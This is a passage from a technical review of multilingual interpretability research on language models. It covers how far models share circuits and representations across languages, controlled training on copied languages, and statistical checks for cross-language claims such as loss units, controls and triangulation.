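To test the diagnosis on a larger scale, they trained only selected attention heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. The table gives accuracy on new two-step questions.

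| Weights trained | Japanese | English | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 23.0% | 15.3% |
| All | 22.4% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Top 40 heads | 20.3% | 27.4% | 18.6% |
| Bottom 100 heads | 17.1% | 26.7% | 17.6% |

Training the top heads improved every language and mostly preserved the model's general abilities, whereas full fine-tuning lowered its English MMLU score from 74.7% to 6.1%. But training the bottom heads, apparently as a control, gave about two-thirds of the average gain, so much of the benefit may come from training only a few heads, regardless of which ones. Missing knowledge is also probably part of the problem, because the model's baseline accuracy in English was only 23%. The routing explanation applies only to questions that the model gets right in English and wrong in other languages.

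The account also assumes that the model answers in two steps. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested this with questions that require two facts from separate documents. In up to 33% of multilingual cases, models got the first step wrong when asked about it separately, yet answered the whole question correctly. In about 18%, they answered both parts correctly but failed on the full question. Bad routing would produce the second pattern, but the first suggests that models often reach the answer another way. Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route and a more direct one in a single English prompt. When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used an intermediate "Texas" step alongside a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

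### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The antonym circuit therefore shows that Haiku can compute an answer this way in three languages, but not how often it does. One would also most expect a shared circuit for prompts like these, which have a single obvious next word and are easy to translate word for word.

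The error nodes are a bigger problem for claims about middle layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, and measured the share of the variation in MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce:

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average output. With the type of activation function that Ameisen and colleagues use, the figure was 32%, and their own method lowered it to 27%. When every layer had the same number of active features, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. So the features are least complete in the region where studies find the most sharing. Error nodes have no incoming edges, and any path that runs through one stops there.

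Cross-layer transcoders may also get a model's steps wrong even when they reproduce its layers' outputs perfectly. Suppose one layer turns "petit" into the concept SMALL, and a later layer turns SMALL into LARGE because the prompt asks for an antonym. A faithful transcoder would use two features, one for each step. But a single early feature that responds to "petit" in an antonym prompt could produce the same outputs by writing SMALL to the first layer's output and LARGE directly to the second's.

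Training favours the single feature. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each active feature by an amount proportional to tanh(c‖d‖a), where a is its activation, ‖d‖ is the length of everything it writes across all layers, and c is a constant. If c × a = 1 and each written vector has length 1, the costs are

- two features: 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52
- one feature writing to both layers: tanh(√2) = 0.89

The graph would then lead straight from "petit" to LARGE, without the SMALL step that French might share with English and Chinese, and this error would make the model look less multilingual than it is. In other cases, an early feature that several languages share could write to many later layers, so the sharing would seem to happen too early. The shortcut needs a separate feature for each combination of word and task, but a dictionary with millions of features has room for them.

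Zhuo's results are consistent with this tendency. Their method allowed the number of active features to vary by layer, and the transcoder used about 14 per token in layer 3, which is easy to reproduce, and fewer than one in the last layer. They suggest that early features can also write to later layers with little extra penalty. Several layers sometimes build up the same feature together, and cross-layer transcoders are designed partly to represent that as one step, so this pattern isn't necessarily a distortion.

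Only some interventions help to distinguish the two. Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's actual output, because their technique makes features before a chosen layer respond as the graph predicts. A more direct test for the example would be to patch SMALL in the original model, at the layer where it should appear, and check whether LARGE changes. Harrasse's models are small enough for researchers to do this across many prompts, and to compare the graphs with ones from transcoders that write to a single layer. The same circuits may not appear in models with hundreds of times as many weights, since even going from 4 layers to 12 changed the pattern.

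## Training models on known language mixtures

Harrasse and colleagues could vary the share of English because they trained their own models. In a released model, many differences between languages occur together. French is closer to English than Hindi is in script, vocabulary and grammar, and most training sets also contain more French than Hindi. If a model's French states resemble its English states more than its Hindi states do, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers can't separate them by inspecting the finished model, but they can by training several small models that differ in only one respect.

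### Copying a language

The cleanest version of this design uses a language and an exact copy of it. Take a corpus of two sentences, "The snow is white" and "The dog is white", and add 2,048 to the number of every token:

| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 310, 12, 87 | 5, 204, 12, 87 |
| Copy | 2053, 2358, 2060, 2135 | 2053, 2252, 2060, 2135 |

The copy has the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies as English but shares no tokens with it. The model isn't given the rule that links the two, and the separate embeddings for tokens 310 and 2358 start as unrelated random vectors. To treat both as "snow", the model has to learn that 2358 occurs among 2053, 2060 and 2135 just as 310 occurs among 5, 12 and 87. If it develops similar states for both, shared tokens can't be the reason.

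K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, made such a copy by shifting the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia, and called it Fake-English. They trained BERT models on two languages at a time, fine-tuned them on sentence inference (XNLI) in the first language, and tested them in the second. The table gives their accuracy; random guessing would score about 33%.

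| Tested on | Trained with English | Trained with Fake-English | Fake-English, word order shuffled in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

Removing all shared vocabulary lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. Shuffling lowered them much more, and on a second task, recognising names, the Hindi score fell from 62.9 to 2.9. K and colleagues conclude that similar structure matters far more than shared words. However, a model trained on shuffled text also learns less about each individual language, so some of this loss may be unrelated to transfer.

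Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, shifted token numbers, as in the example. They trained a tiny BERT, with hidden states of 64 numbers, on an easy-to-read New Testament and its copy. Each model took less than 40 minutes to train, so they could repeat every experiment with five random seeds. Their multilinguality score is

μ = ¼ (ρ₀ + ρ₈ + τ₀ + τ₈)

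where ρ is how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its own copy, τ is the same for single words, and the subscripts are layers. For the standard model, this is (0.16 + 0.97 + 0.88 + 0.79) / 4 = 0.70.

| Change to the standard model | Score | Perplexity on training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 9 |
| Separate special tokens for each language | 0.66 | 9 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 | 9 |
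| Both of these, and no random word replacement | 0.12 | 10 |
| All three, in a much larger model | 0.00 | 1 |
| A different half of the text for each language | 0.25 | 14 |
| Copy written backwards | 0.01 | 11 |

BERT's position vectors encode where each token is in the sentence. Random replacement, a step in BERT's training, swaps some words for arbitrary tokens, which may come from the other language. With all these links between the languages removed and many more weights than it needed, the model learned both languages but shared almost nothing between them. Dufter and Schütze see this as evidence that models share across languages partly because their capacity is limited.

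The backwards copy gave the most surprising result. It keeps every word's neighbours, and the model learned it nearly as well, but represented the two languages separately. Dufter and Schütze suggest that this is because the first word of an English sentence matches the last word of its copy, whose position depends on the sentence's length. This explanation applies to models with a vector for each absolute position, while many newer decoders encode relative distances instead. The effect was smaller with real languages in a larger BERT, where reversing German lowered English-to-German transfer from 57% to 41%.

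### One large language and one small one

Llama 2's training data were about 90% English, which one might expect to discourage sharing. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, found the opposite for copied languages. They trained GPT-2-style decoders, mostly with 85 million weights outside the embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They assigned each passage at random to one of the copies, so no passage appeared in two languages. Their main measure is token efficiency:

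TEff = (tokens a monolingual model needs for the same perplexity) / (tokens of that language in the mix)

A value above 1 means that the other languages helped.

| Training mix | Perplexity, first / second language | TEff, first / second language |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, 50% each | 26.1 / 26.1 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90% and 10% | 22.5 / 32.8 | 1.00 / 2.08 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | 35.5 / 35.7 | 1.69 / 1.67 |
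| Ten copies, one with 50% | 24.6 / 33.4 | 1.15 / 3.56 |

With an equal split between two copies of the same language, the copies interfered with each other, and the model did worse than a monolingual model trained on half as much text, which had a perplexity of 25.3. With the 90/10 split, the model saw only 120 million tokens of the rarer copy but did as well on it as a monolingual model trained on about 250 million.

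The internal measures changed in the same direction. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a token and its copy was 0.02 with the equal split and 0.28 with the 90/10 split. The similarity between gradients from matching passages rose from 0.07 to 0.53, so with the 90/10 split, training on one copy moved the weights more in a direction that helped the other.

The equal-split result seems to conflict with Dufter and Schütze's score of 0.70. One likely reason is that their two languages contained the same sentences. When they gave each language a different half of the text, the score fell to 0.25. Their model was also much smaller.

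Schäfer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with English and French. With 10% French, TEff for French was 1.05, or 1.27 when the two languages shared the tokens that occur in both. But hidden states and gradients were no more similar than with an equal split, and longer training pushed TEff below 1. A rare language also has more to gain from any help from another language, so a TEff above 1 doesn't show that the imbalance made the model share more. Schäfer and colleagues call the evidence for real languages inconclusive, so their result is only a tentative explanation for the sharing in mostly English models.

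### Shared words and translated text

K and colleagues' finding that shared vocabulary hardly matters has not held in every later study. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) trains models on English and one other real language, and controls which tokens the two share. Models with no shared tokens transferred significantly worse than all the others, for every language pair, on both sentence inference and question answering. Sharing all overlapping tokens gave the best result in six of eleven evaluations, and sharing only those with similar meanings did so in four. Even sharing only tokens with different meanings in the two languages worked better than sharing none.

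The sentence-inference differences in K's study are in the same direction but much smaller, so the importance of shared words probably depends on the model and its training. Most studies can't measure how much shared words matter. According to *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), many of them assign the same token to every word form that occurs in both languages. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses copied languages to test whether a preference for hierarchical grammar rules carries over from a first language to a second one with the same syntax but a different vocabulary.

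Developers also often add translated sentence pairs to the training data in the hope that the model will represent different languages more similarly. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested this at a more realistic scale in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. They trained four decoders with 1.4 billion weights on 200 billion tokens each, with four times as much English as Finnish. Translation pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data.

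Including translation pairs in the training data made little difference. Leino and Tiedemann compared English and Finnish representations using a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear combinations of English coordinates that correlate with combinations of Finnish ones. The score peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above its level in an untrained model or with shuffled sentence pairs. The model trained without translation pairs had 4,666 Finnish neurons by Kojima's criterion, with average precision of at least 0.75, and the models trained with them had between 4,485 and 4,538.

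This is consistent with Dufter and Schütze's finding that parallel text helps. That study varied whether the two languages had the same content, and never put a sentence and its copy side by side. Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's data from the translation collections, so they mainly varied whether the model saw a text and its translation together.

### When languages begin to share

Researchers can also follow one model through training by applying the same measure to checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained the encoder XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. For each checkpoint, they trained linear probes on the final layer and tested each probe in the language it was trained on and in others.

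Within every language, probes for grammatical links between words reached 98% of their best accuracy by training step 20,000. Transfer between languages took longer, on average reaching 98% of its best level at step 115,000 for grammatical links, 200,000 for parts of speech and 274,000 for sentence inference. Timing varied widely between language pairs, and transfer emerged in the expected task order in only about 21% of them.

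The choice of layer may have affected these dates. Blevins and colleagues found that the final layer lost information late in training while lower layers kept improving. In labelling grammatical relations, the best layer finished an average of 7.6 points ahead of the final layer. A pair that seems to start sharing late in the final layer may therefore have started earlier in another.

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* extended this work to decoders, studying BLOOM and a 257-million-parameter model trained on 16 languages. In BLOOM-560M, a probe could identify the language well at every layer at step 1,000. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57% at the first layer and had also dipped in the middle layers. The researchers also scored every neuron on how well it detects sentences containing each of 200 concepts, such as "house" or "earthquake". The scores correlated weakly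 between languages at step 1,000 and much more strongly at step 400,000. They conclude that the model first learns separate versions of a concept and later merges them to save space. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar merging, using sparse dictionaries trained on several checkpoints at once.

An intervention study found sharing earlier in training. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated Dumas's test with averaged states on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. From early in training, averages taken from other languages worked about as well as, or better than, asking for the translation directly for most language pairs.

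The two results may both be right, because "early" refers to different amounts of training in each. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if its checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first one comes after about 150 billion tokens. BLOOM's entire training run used 350 billion. A stage of separate concepts could therefore have ended before Körner's first measurement.

Körner and colleagues also read many of the answers, and what they found complicates the original finding that averaging improves translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model answered "avocado", and with one it answered "attorney", which is the answer in the dataset. Only the "lawyer" meaning is common to the other languages, so averaging selects it. This raises the score, even though "avocado" was also a correct translation.

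Whether sharing appears at all can also depend on the measure. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tracked λ, the share of tokens whose states fit another language's cluster better than their own, during BLOOM's training. In the 1.1-billion-weight version, λ rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In BLOOM-560M it never rose above 0.26, even though the concept neurons in that model came to agree across languages. They call the jump an abrupt phase transition, but they had only about six checkpoints per model size, and a gradual rise over 90,000 steps could look the same. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* found a similar disagreement between language estimates throughout training.

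### Methods against a known answer

Controlled training could help settle such disagreements. If researchers know how much two languages share inside a model, they can check whether a method gives the right answer. The simplest case is an untrained model, which has learned nothing about how the languages correspond. Dufter and Schütze compared hidden states to match each word of a sentence with its counterpart in the copy. The trained model had an F1 score of 1.00, but the untrained model scored 0.97. Both sentences use the same position vectors, so words in the same position match regardless of what the model has learned. When each language had its own position vectors, the untrained model's score fell to 0.02. Dufter and Schütze therefore left word alignment out of their multilinguality score.

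Leino and Tiedemann found a milder version of the problem. In their untrained model, translations had more similar states than random sentence pairs did, perhaps because names and numbers use the same tokens in English and Finnish.

Constructing a model with a known amount of sharing is harder. Copying a language controls how similar the languages are but doesn't determine how much the model shares between them. Schäfer's 50/50 and 90/10 models each learned a pair of identical languages, but ended up with very different internal similarity. To control sharing, researchers would have to build it into the architecture, for instance by giving each language its own weights in layers 1–4 and 9–12 of a 12-layer model and a common set in layers 5–8. A method for finding shared neurons or circuits should then find them only in layers 5–8. The test would be less clear for similarity measures, because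 states in the language-specific layers might still come to resemble each other.

The work by K, Dufter, Schäfer and Leino doesn't include a test of this kind. Holmström and colleagues probably come closest to a systematic comparison, but they used 21 released models, where nobody knows the true amount of sharing. They compared four measures with how well each model transferred from English to other languages on five tasks. Besides λ and CKA, these were

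- ANC, the average correlation between a coordinate's values on sentences and on their translations
- ILO, which is high when a token's five nearest neighbours often come from other languages

| Model | λ | CKA | ANC | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
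| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation with transfer, all 21 models | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.90 | |

λ puts XGLM, which trained on 30 languages, level with a mostly English model. The cause is a preparatory step that keeps only the directions containing 98% of the variation between states. In every model with a high λ, just two directions were left. A probe couldn't identify the language from those two, but it was 96–99% accurate on the directions that the step had thrown away. The high λ therefore partly reflects the removal of information about language.

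ILO was the only measure that still predicted transfer when Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family. They don't consider it validated, because transfer also depends on things like shared vocabulary and the amount of training text. They suggest controlled training as a next step.

### From small models to large ones

Some of these experiments are too small to settle what happens in a large model. Schäfer's largest model had about 336 million weights. In the English–French mixes, the rarer language gained more from the other one in a larger model, but less with longer training. Copied languages also leave out most of what makes translation difficult, such as words with no exact equivalent. Schäfer and colleagues treat transfer between them as an upper limit on how much a model could transfer between real languages without shared tokens.

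Researchers also train models on fully artificial languages, which are further from real text. Resck and colleagues call these languages a promising testbed and cite Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), who trained models on them to see what carries over to natural languages. The results depend on the artificial language's design. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, introduced one that transferred to English better than those in earlier work.

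Chance differences between training runs are a problem for models of any size. For Dufter and Schütze's model with three links cut, word translation accuracy at layer 0 averaged 0.18 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single run could have suggested either no sharing or quite a lot. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) trained small models on facts written in synthetic languages and found that accuracy within a language didn't predict accuracy across languages. One model eventually answered every cross-lingual question correctly and another did not. Leino and Tiedemann trained only one model for each share of translated text, so their difference of 3–4% in the number of Finnish neurons could easily be noise.

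## Checks that a claim should pass across languages

Nobody knows how much two languages share inside a released model, so researchers have to support claims about such a model by ruling out other explanations. Suppose a researcher switches off a group of neurons, sees performance drop more in English than in Hindi, and wants to call them English neurons. The checks start with the choice of text, because a mistake there makes everything after it hard to interpret, and end with repeating the result in other models.

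### Parallel content

If the English texts are film reviews and the Hindi texts are news reports, neurons that seem specific to English may have more to do with reviews than with English. Parallel text, which has the same content in each language, removes this explanation. Tests written separately for each country don't, because, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out, nobody has matched their questions for difficulty. Even tests of the same grammatical rule can differ a lot in size. MultiBLiMP, a set of subject-verb agreement tests, has 7 items for Gujarati and 4,615 for Old Russian, and Chinese has no such agreement to test.

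Translated text carries traces of the source language. Translators often keep the original word order, translate idioms literally and leave foreign names and settings in place. Hindi translated from English is therefore likely to be somewhat more like English than text originally written in Hindi. This could make the model's Hindi states look closer to its English ones than they are in ordinary use, which would favour the English-pivot account. Unchecked machine translation also adds errors. *Apples to Apples?* describes professional translations as safer, and maths questions as less sensitive to translation than most other material.

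A researcher can repeat the ablation on text that Hindi speakers wrote, or use sentence pairs translated in both directions to see whether the result depends on which language was the original.

### Matched token positions

Another error is to compare a whole word in one language with part of a word in the other. If "snow" is one token and its translation is four, a probe or patch at the first of the four may fail only because the model has not yet processed the rest of the word. It is usually better to compare the last token of each aligned word, or the last token of the prompt, and to check neighbouring positions.

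Interventions at matching positions can still differ in strength between languages. Schut and colleagues needed rules of thumb to compare sentences of different lengths in token-by-token causal tracing. They also note that models are more confident in some languages, so disrupting the output in those languages may take more noise. The same amount of noise in English and Hindi could then make a component look important in only one of them.

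### Comparable outcome measures

Suppose a sentence is 10 tokens and 50 bytes long in English and 25 tokens long in Hindi, and switching off the neurons adds 5 nats to the total loss of each version. In *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026), Hindi needed 2.59 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so the Hindi version would be about 130 bytes long.

| Damage measured per | English | Hindi |
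|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 5 nats | 5 nats |
| Token | 5 / 10 = 0.5 | 5 / 25 = 0.2 |
| Byte | 5 / 50 = 0.100 | 5 / 130 = 0.038 |

Measured per token, the neurons seem to matter two and a half times as much in English as in Hindi, although the harm to the sentence is the same. Perplexity exaggerates this gap, especially for larger effects, because it is an exponential of the per-token loss. Here it would rise by 65% in English and 22% in Hindi. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens doesn't help, because the two scripts use different numbers of bytes per character.

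*Apples to Apples?* tested these measures on 50 small GPT-2 models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other. Loss per byte was lower when the text took more bytes (correlation −0.94), and loss per token was lower when it took more tokens (−0.93). Loss per sentence had no significant correlation with the number of bytes, tokens or characters. In BLOOM, Russian had the best per-token loss of four languages, although the training data contained little Russian. BLOOM's tokeniser splits Russian into many small tokens, which lowers the average loss per token.

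Loss per sentence is thus the best default for parallel text, but one translation may state something that another only implies, and languages may differ in how much information a typical sentence contains. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) compared English with alternative German versions of the same sentences, including paraphrases, and found that 47% of the samples gave inconsistent rankings on total loss, although averages over whole sets of translations were consistent. *Apples to Apples?* found that the ranking of English and German became stable at around 500 sentences, so an ablation result from 20 sentence pairs could easily depend on the translator.

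Loss per byte works better for comparing models on the same text in one language, because the number of bytes is then fixed. Even there, it isn't neutral between tokenisers, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show with untrained models. A model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ V

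A model that has learned nothing and gives every token equal probability scores 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 bits per byte if its vocabulary has 32,768 tokens and its tokeniser produces 250 tokens per 1,000 bytes of text. With 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary and 220 per 1,000 bytes, it scores 0.22 × 18 = 3.96, so the first tokeniser gets the better score although neither model has learned anything. The vocabulary size with the best score on this measure was about 24,000 for English, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. This effect matters less for ablation damage, which is the difference between two losses of the same model with the same tokeniser.

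When there is no parallel text, researchers can approximately correct for differences in byte counts between languages. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) estimates the "byte premium" of 1,155 languages, which is how many bytes a language needs relative to another to express the same content. Multiplying the Hindi damage per byte by Hindi's premium of 2.59 again gives 0.100, the same as in English. The premium is an average, so it may be wrong for a particular kind of text.

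Accuracy avoids the choice of unit, but it measures something else. In a multiple-choice test where each option is a fixed string, the loss on the right answer splits into two parts:

−log p(answer) = −log P(any option) − log P(right option | any option)

Suppose an ablation lowers the total probability a model gives to the answer options from 0.8 to 0.08 but leaves its preferences among them unchanged. The loss on the correct option rises by 2.3 nats, while accuracy stays the same because the test only compares the options. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss into these two parts for 49 released models and found that most of the difference between tokenisers was in the total probability given to the options. A change in that probability may also explain why switching off the same kind of neurons made Llama 2 write worse Vietnamese in one study but hardly changed its Vietnamese test scores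 in another. A study should therefore report both loss and accuracy, along with the scores before the ablation, since accuracy in Hindi, for example, can't fall much if the model was already guessing.

Similarity scores need a baseline for each pair of languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares models' written reasoning across languages. It calibrates cosine similarities separately for each language pair because the lowest and highest values differ between pairs.

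### Controls and off-target languages

Random neurons, shuffled donors and control tasks test whether any component, sentence or label would produce the same effect. In multilingual work, researchers need to run these controls separately in each language. Suppose switching off a random group of neurons adds 1 nat of loss per sentence in English and 4 in Hindi, perhaps because the model's Hindi is more fragile. Switching off the suspected English neurons adds 5 nats in both languages. Although these totals are equal, the suspected neurons do 4 nats more damage than the random group in English and only 1 more in Hindi.

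Testing off-target languages can show that damage that looks specific to one language is general. The tests should include close relatives of the target language, since disabling neurons identified for Spanish could do little harm in Chinese and Japanese but as much harm in French as in Spanish. Reporting each language separately also helps. If one of six off-target languages loses 1.5 points and the others lose nothing, the average loss is only 0.25.

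A significant effect in English and a non-significant one in Hindi don't establish that the effects differ. Suppose the damage is 5 nats in English and 3 in Hindi, each with a standard error of 2. Only the English effect is significant at the usual level, but the difference of 2 nats isn't significant either, since its standard error is about 2.8 if the two estimates are independent. With parallel text, researchers can calculate the difference in damage for each sentence pair and estimate the standard error from those differences, which often makes it smaller.

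### Unseen text and unseen languages

If researchers choose components because they work on certain sentences, some of those components will have worked there by chance. The final test therefore needs text that wasn't used to choose them, and also new languages if the claim is about languages in general.

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse features that make Google's Gemma models start translating. They used 98 examples in four settings, which combined English, Chinese and Japanese in different roles. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, 22 features were often active in all four settings, and removing them changed the hidden state in a consistent direction. Many researchers might have called these features language-independent.

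They then set each feature to zero or doubled its activation on 862 other examples and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. The table shows the range of changes across the four settings for three of the features.

| Feature | Effect of doubling | Effect of setting to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
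| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

Only the first two behaved like a switch for translation. Each was the only one of its model's 22 features to do so, and most of the others had small effects or effects that changed direction between settings. Judged by ablation alone, the layer-12 feature would seem to be the most important translation feature in Gemma 3, but doubling it also made translations worse. Good translation in Gemma evidently depends on this feature staying near its normal value, which doesn't mean that the feature starts translation.

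Nguyen and colleagues then tested the two successful features in 23 settings, which added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In every setting, doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved translation and setting it to zero worsened translation. The Gemma 3 feature had the same effects in all but one setting, Arabic to English with an Arabic prompt, though its gains were significant in only 18 of the 23. They suggest that Gemma 3 had less room to improve because it translated better to begin with.

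The 21 other features in each model work well as controls because they passed the same selection. The main weakness is that the wording of the prompts may carry traces of English even when neither language in a pair is English. To get pairs such as Chinese and Japanese, the researchers matched examples through a shared English sentence.

### Which languages count as separate evidence

A result in French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, German and Dutch sounds like six confirmations. But these languages have a common ancestor, use the same alphabet, share many words and all have a lot of text online. If the result depends on any of these things, it will appear in all six. For n languages whose results all correlate with each other by ρ, the effective number of independent languages is

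n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between languages' results is 0.8, six languages provide as much evidence as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.2, they provide as much as 3. Researchers rarely know the correlation, but the formula shows why adding Portuguese to a study of Spanish and Italian contributes less evidence than adding Turkish.

The literature concentrates on a few languages. According to Resck and colleagues, 30% of the work on high- and medium-resource languages involves Chinese, 16% German and 10% French. This group contains languages that make up over 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Languages below that threshold, such as Tamil and Basque, appear in only 8% of the papers they reviewed, or about 18 of 226. Their search terms included every language with over a million speakers, so a narrow search probably doesn't explain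 the low share. They find that researchers mostly use the better-resourced languages as examples of "non-English" text and pay little attention to what distinguishes them.

Testing a claim on distant languages isn't enough if script, grammar and data size all change together. Some languages help separate these factors. Hindi and Urdu have very similar grammar and everyday vocabulary but different scripts, so a component that works in only one of them may be responding to the script. Vietnamese uses Latin letters but isn't related to any European language, so it can show whether an effect attributed to relatedness comes from the alphabet instead.

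### Other models and training runs

A mechanism found in one model may depend on that model's size, training data or random starting weights. To check this, researchers must decide what counts as finding the same mechanism in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possibilities. Components in different models could have the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar time in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

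Trott then examined attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, with little variation between runs of the same size. Their positions in the network varied much more. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so a researcher who looked for "layer 3, head 5" in a new run could miss a mechanism that had formed in another head.

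These were English models with at most 410 million weights, and attending to the preceding token is about the simplest thing a head can do. A mechanism for Hindi agreement could vary more between runs, especially if the model saw little Hindi. Testing two released models is a reasonable start when researchers lack the compute to train several, but models, like languages, can be related. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have the same developer, so a result found in both is weaker evidence than one found in Gemma and BLOOM.

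### Triangulation

*Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, turns several of these checks into a rule for accepting circuits, which it calls triangulation. Researchers rewrite an input in ways that keep its meaning, for example by translating it or changing its style. They accept a proposed circuit only if intervening on it has a large enough effect in the same direction on all of these variants. The relation between the circuit's internal states and the model's score on the task must also stay the same.

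Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives a revised version with four kinds of test. For a circuit that is supposed to track whether a subject is plural, they would be:

- Disabling the circuit lowers the right verb's lead over the wrong one by at least a set amount.
- Copying the circuit's state from a singular sentence into a plural one moves the output towards the singular verb.
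- Copying it from another plural sentence, in the same or another language, changes almost nothing.
- Changing components that track only the language or script also changes almost nothing.

The last test detects circuits whose effect comes from a surface cue. The score T is the share of sampled tests that the circuit passes, and T(e) is the share it passes in language e. Long accepts the circuit if T and every T(e) are at least a threshold η. Suppose η is 0.80 and a circuit scores 0.95 in English, Italian and German but 0.55 in Hindi. Its average is 0.85, but Long's rule rejects it because its Hindi score is below 0.80.

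Researchers choose the threshold η by running the same tests on placebo circuits, which are random or built to predict something irrelevant such as the script. They set η so that only a small share of placebos, for example 5%, would pass. They also need enough tests to estimate T, the circuit's true pass rate, precisely. If a circuit passes 17 out of 20 tests and all values of T were equally likely beforehand, the 95% interval for T is roughly 0.64 to 0.95, so T could still be above or below 0.80.

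Keeping the meaning fixed across variants is difficult. In Long's main example, English-to-French translation, changing "he" to "she" changes the meaning because French may need to mark the person's gender elsewhere in the sentence, so a variant must preserve this information to count as equivalent. Long suggests checking the variants with rules or human annotators, and deliberately changing a name or a fact in some of them to confirm that the procedure detects the change.

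Neither paper reports an empirical test of triangulation. Long describes the models, datasets and expected outcomes of an experiment but gives no results, so we don't know whether the rule rejects more false circuits than ordinary patching does. The planned languages are English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Greek, all related European languages. Nguyen and colleagues came close to part of the idea by requiring effects in a consistent direction across many language settings, but they tested single features, didn't use the rule, and had no test for surface cues.

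### Mechanisms that should differ between languages

The main objection to triangulation is that languages may express the same function in different ways, or may lack it altogether. Zhang and colleagues found past-tense heads that mattered much more in English than in Chinese, where verbs don't change for tense. A rule that requires the same effect in both languages would reject these heads, even though the model uses them to write English.

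Long allows for some of this by testing a "mechanism class", a family of circuits with one member per language. The Italian circuit can then have different heads from the English one, as long as both do the same job. To copy states between them, researchers train a map that converts Italian activations into the English circuit's coordinates. Elsewhere in the paper, Long still calls a language-specific circuit "spurious", which doesn't fit well with this idea.

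The extra freedom makes the test easier to pass, because a flexible enough map could produce much of the result itself. Long would train the map on separate data and limit how far it can distort the activations. Giving the placebo circuits their own maps would be another safeguard, since they would start to pass too if the maps were responsible. A pass would also support a weaker conclusion. It would mean that the model has a mechanism for plural subjects in both languages, but not that the languages share any components.

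A study can avoid much of the problem by stating in advance where an effect should appear. For example, attention heads that mark plural subjects on the verb should matter in English, Italian and Hindi but not in Chinese. Heads that handle the gender of "neige" should matter for many French nouns, sentence types and styles, but do little in English. The meaning-preserving variants used to test the gender claim would all be in French.

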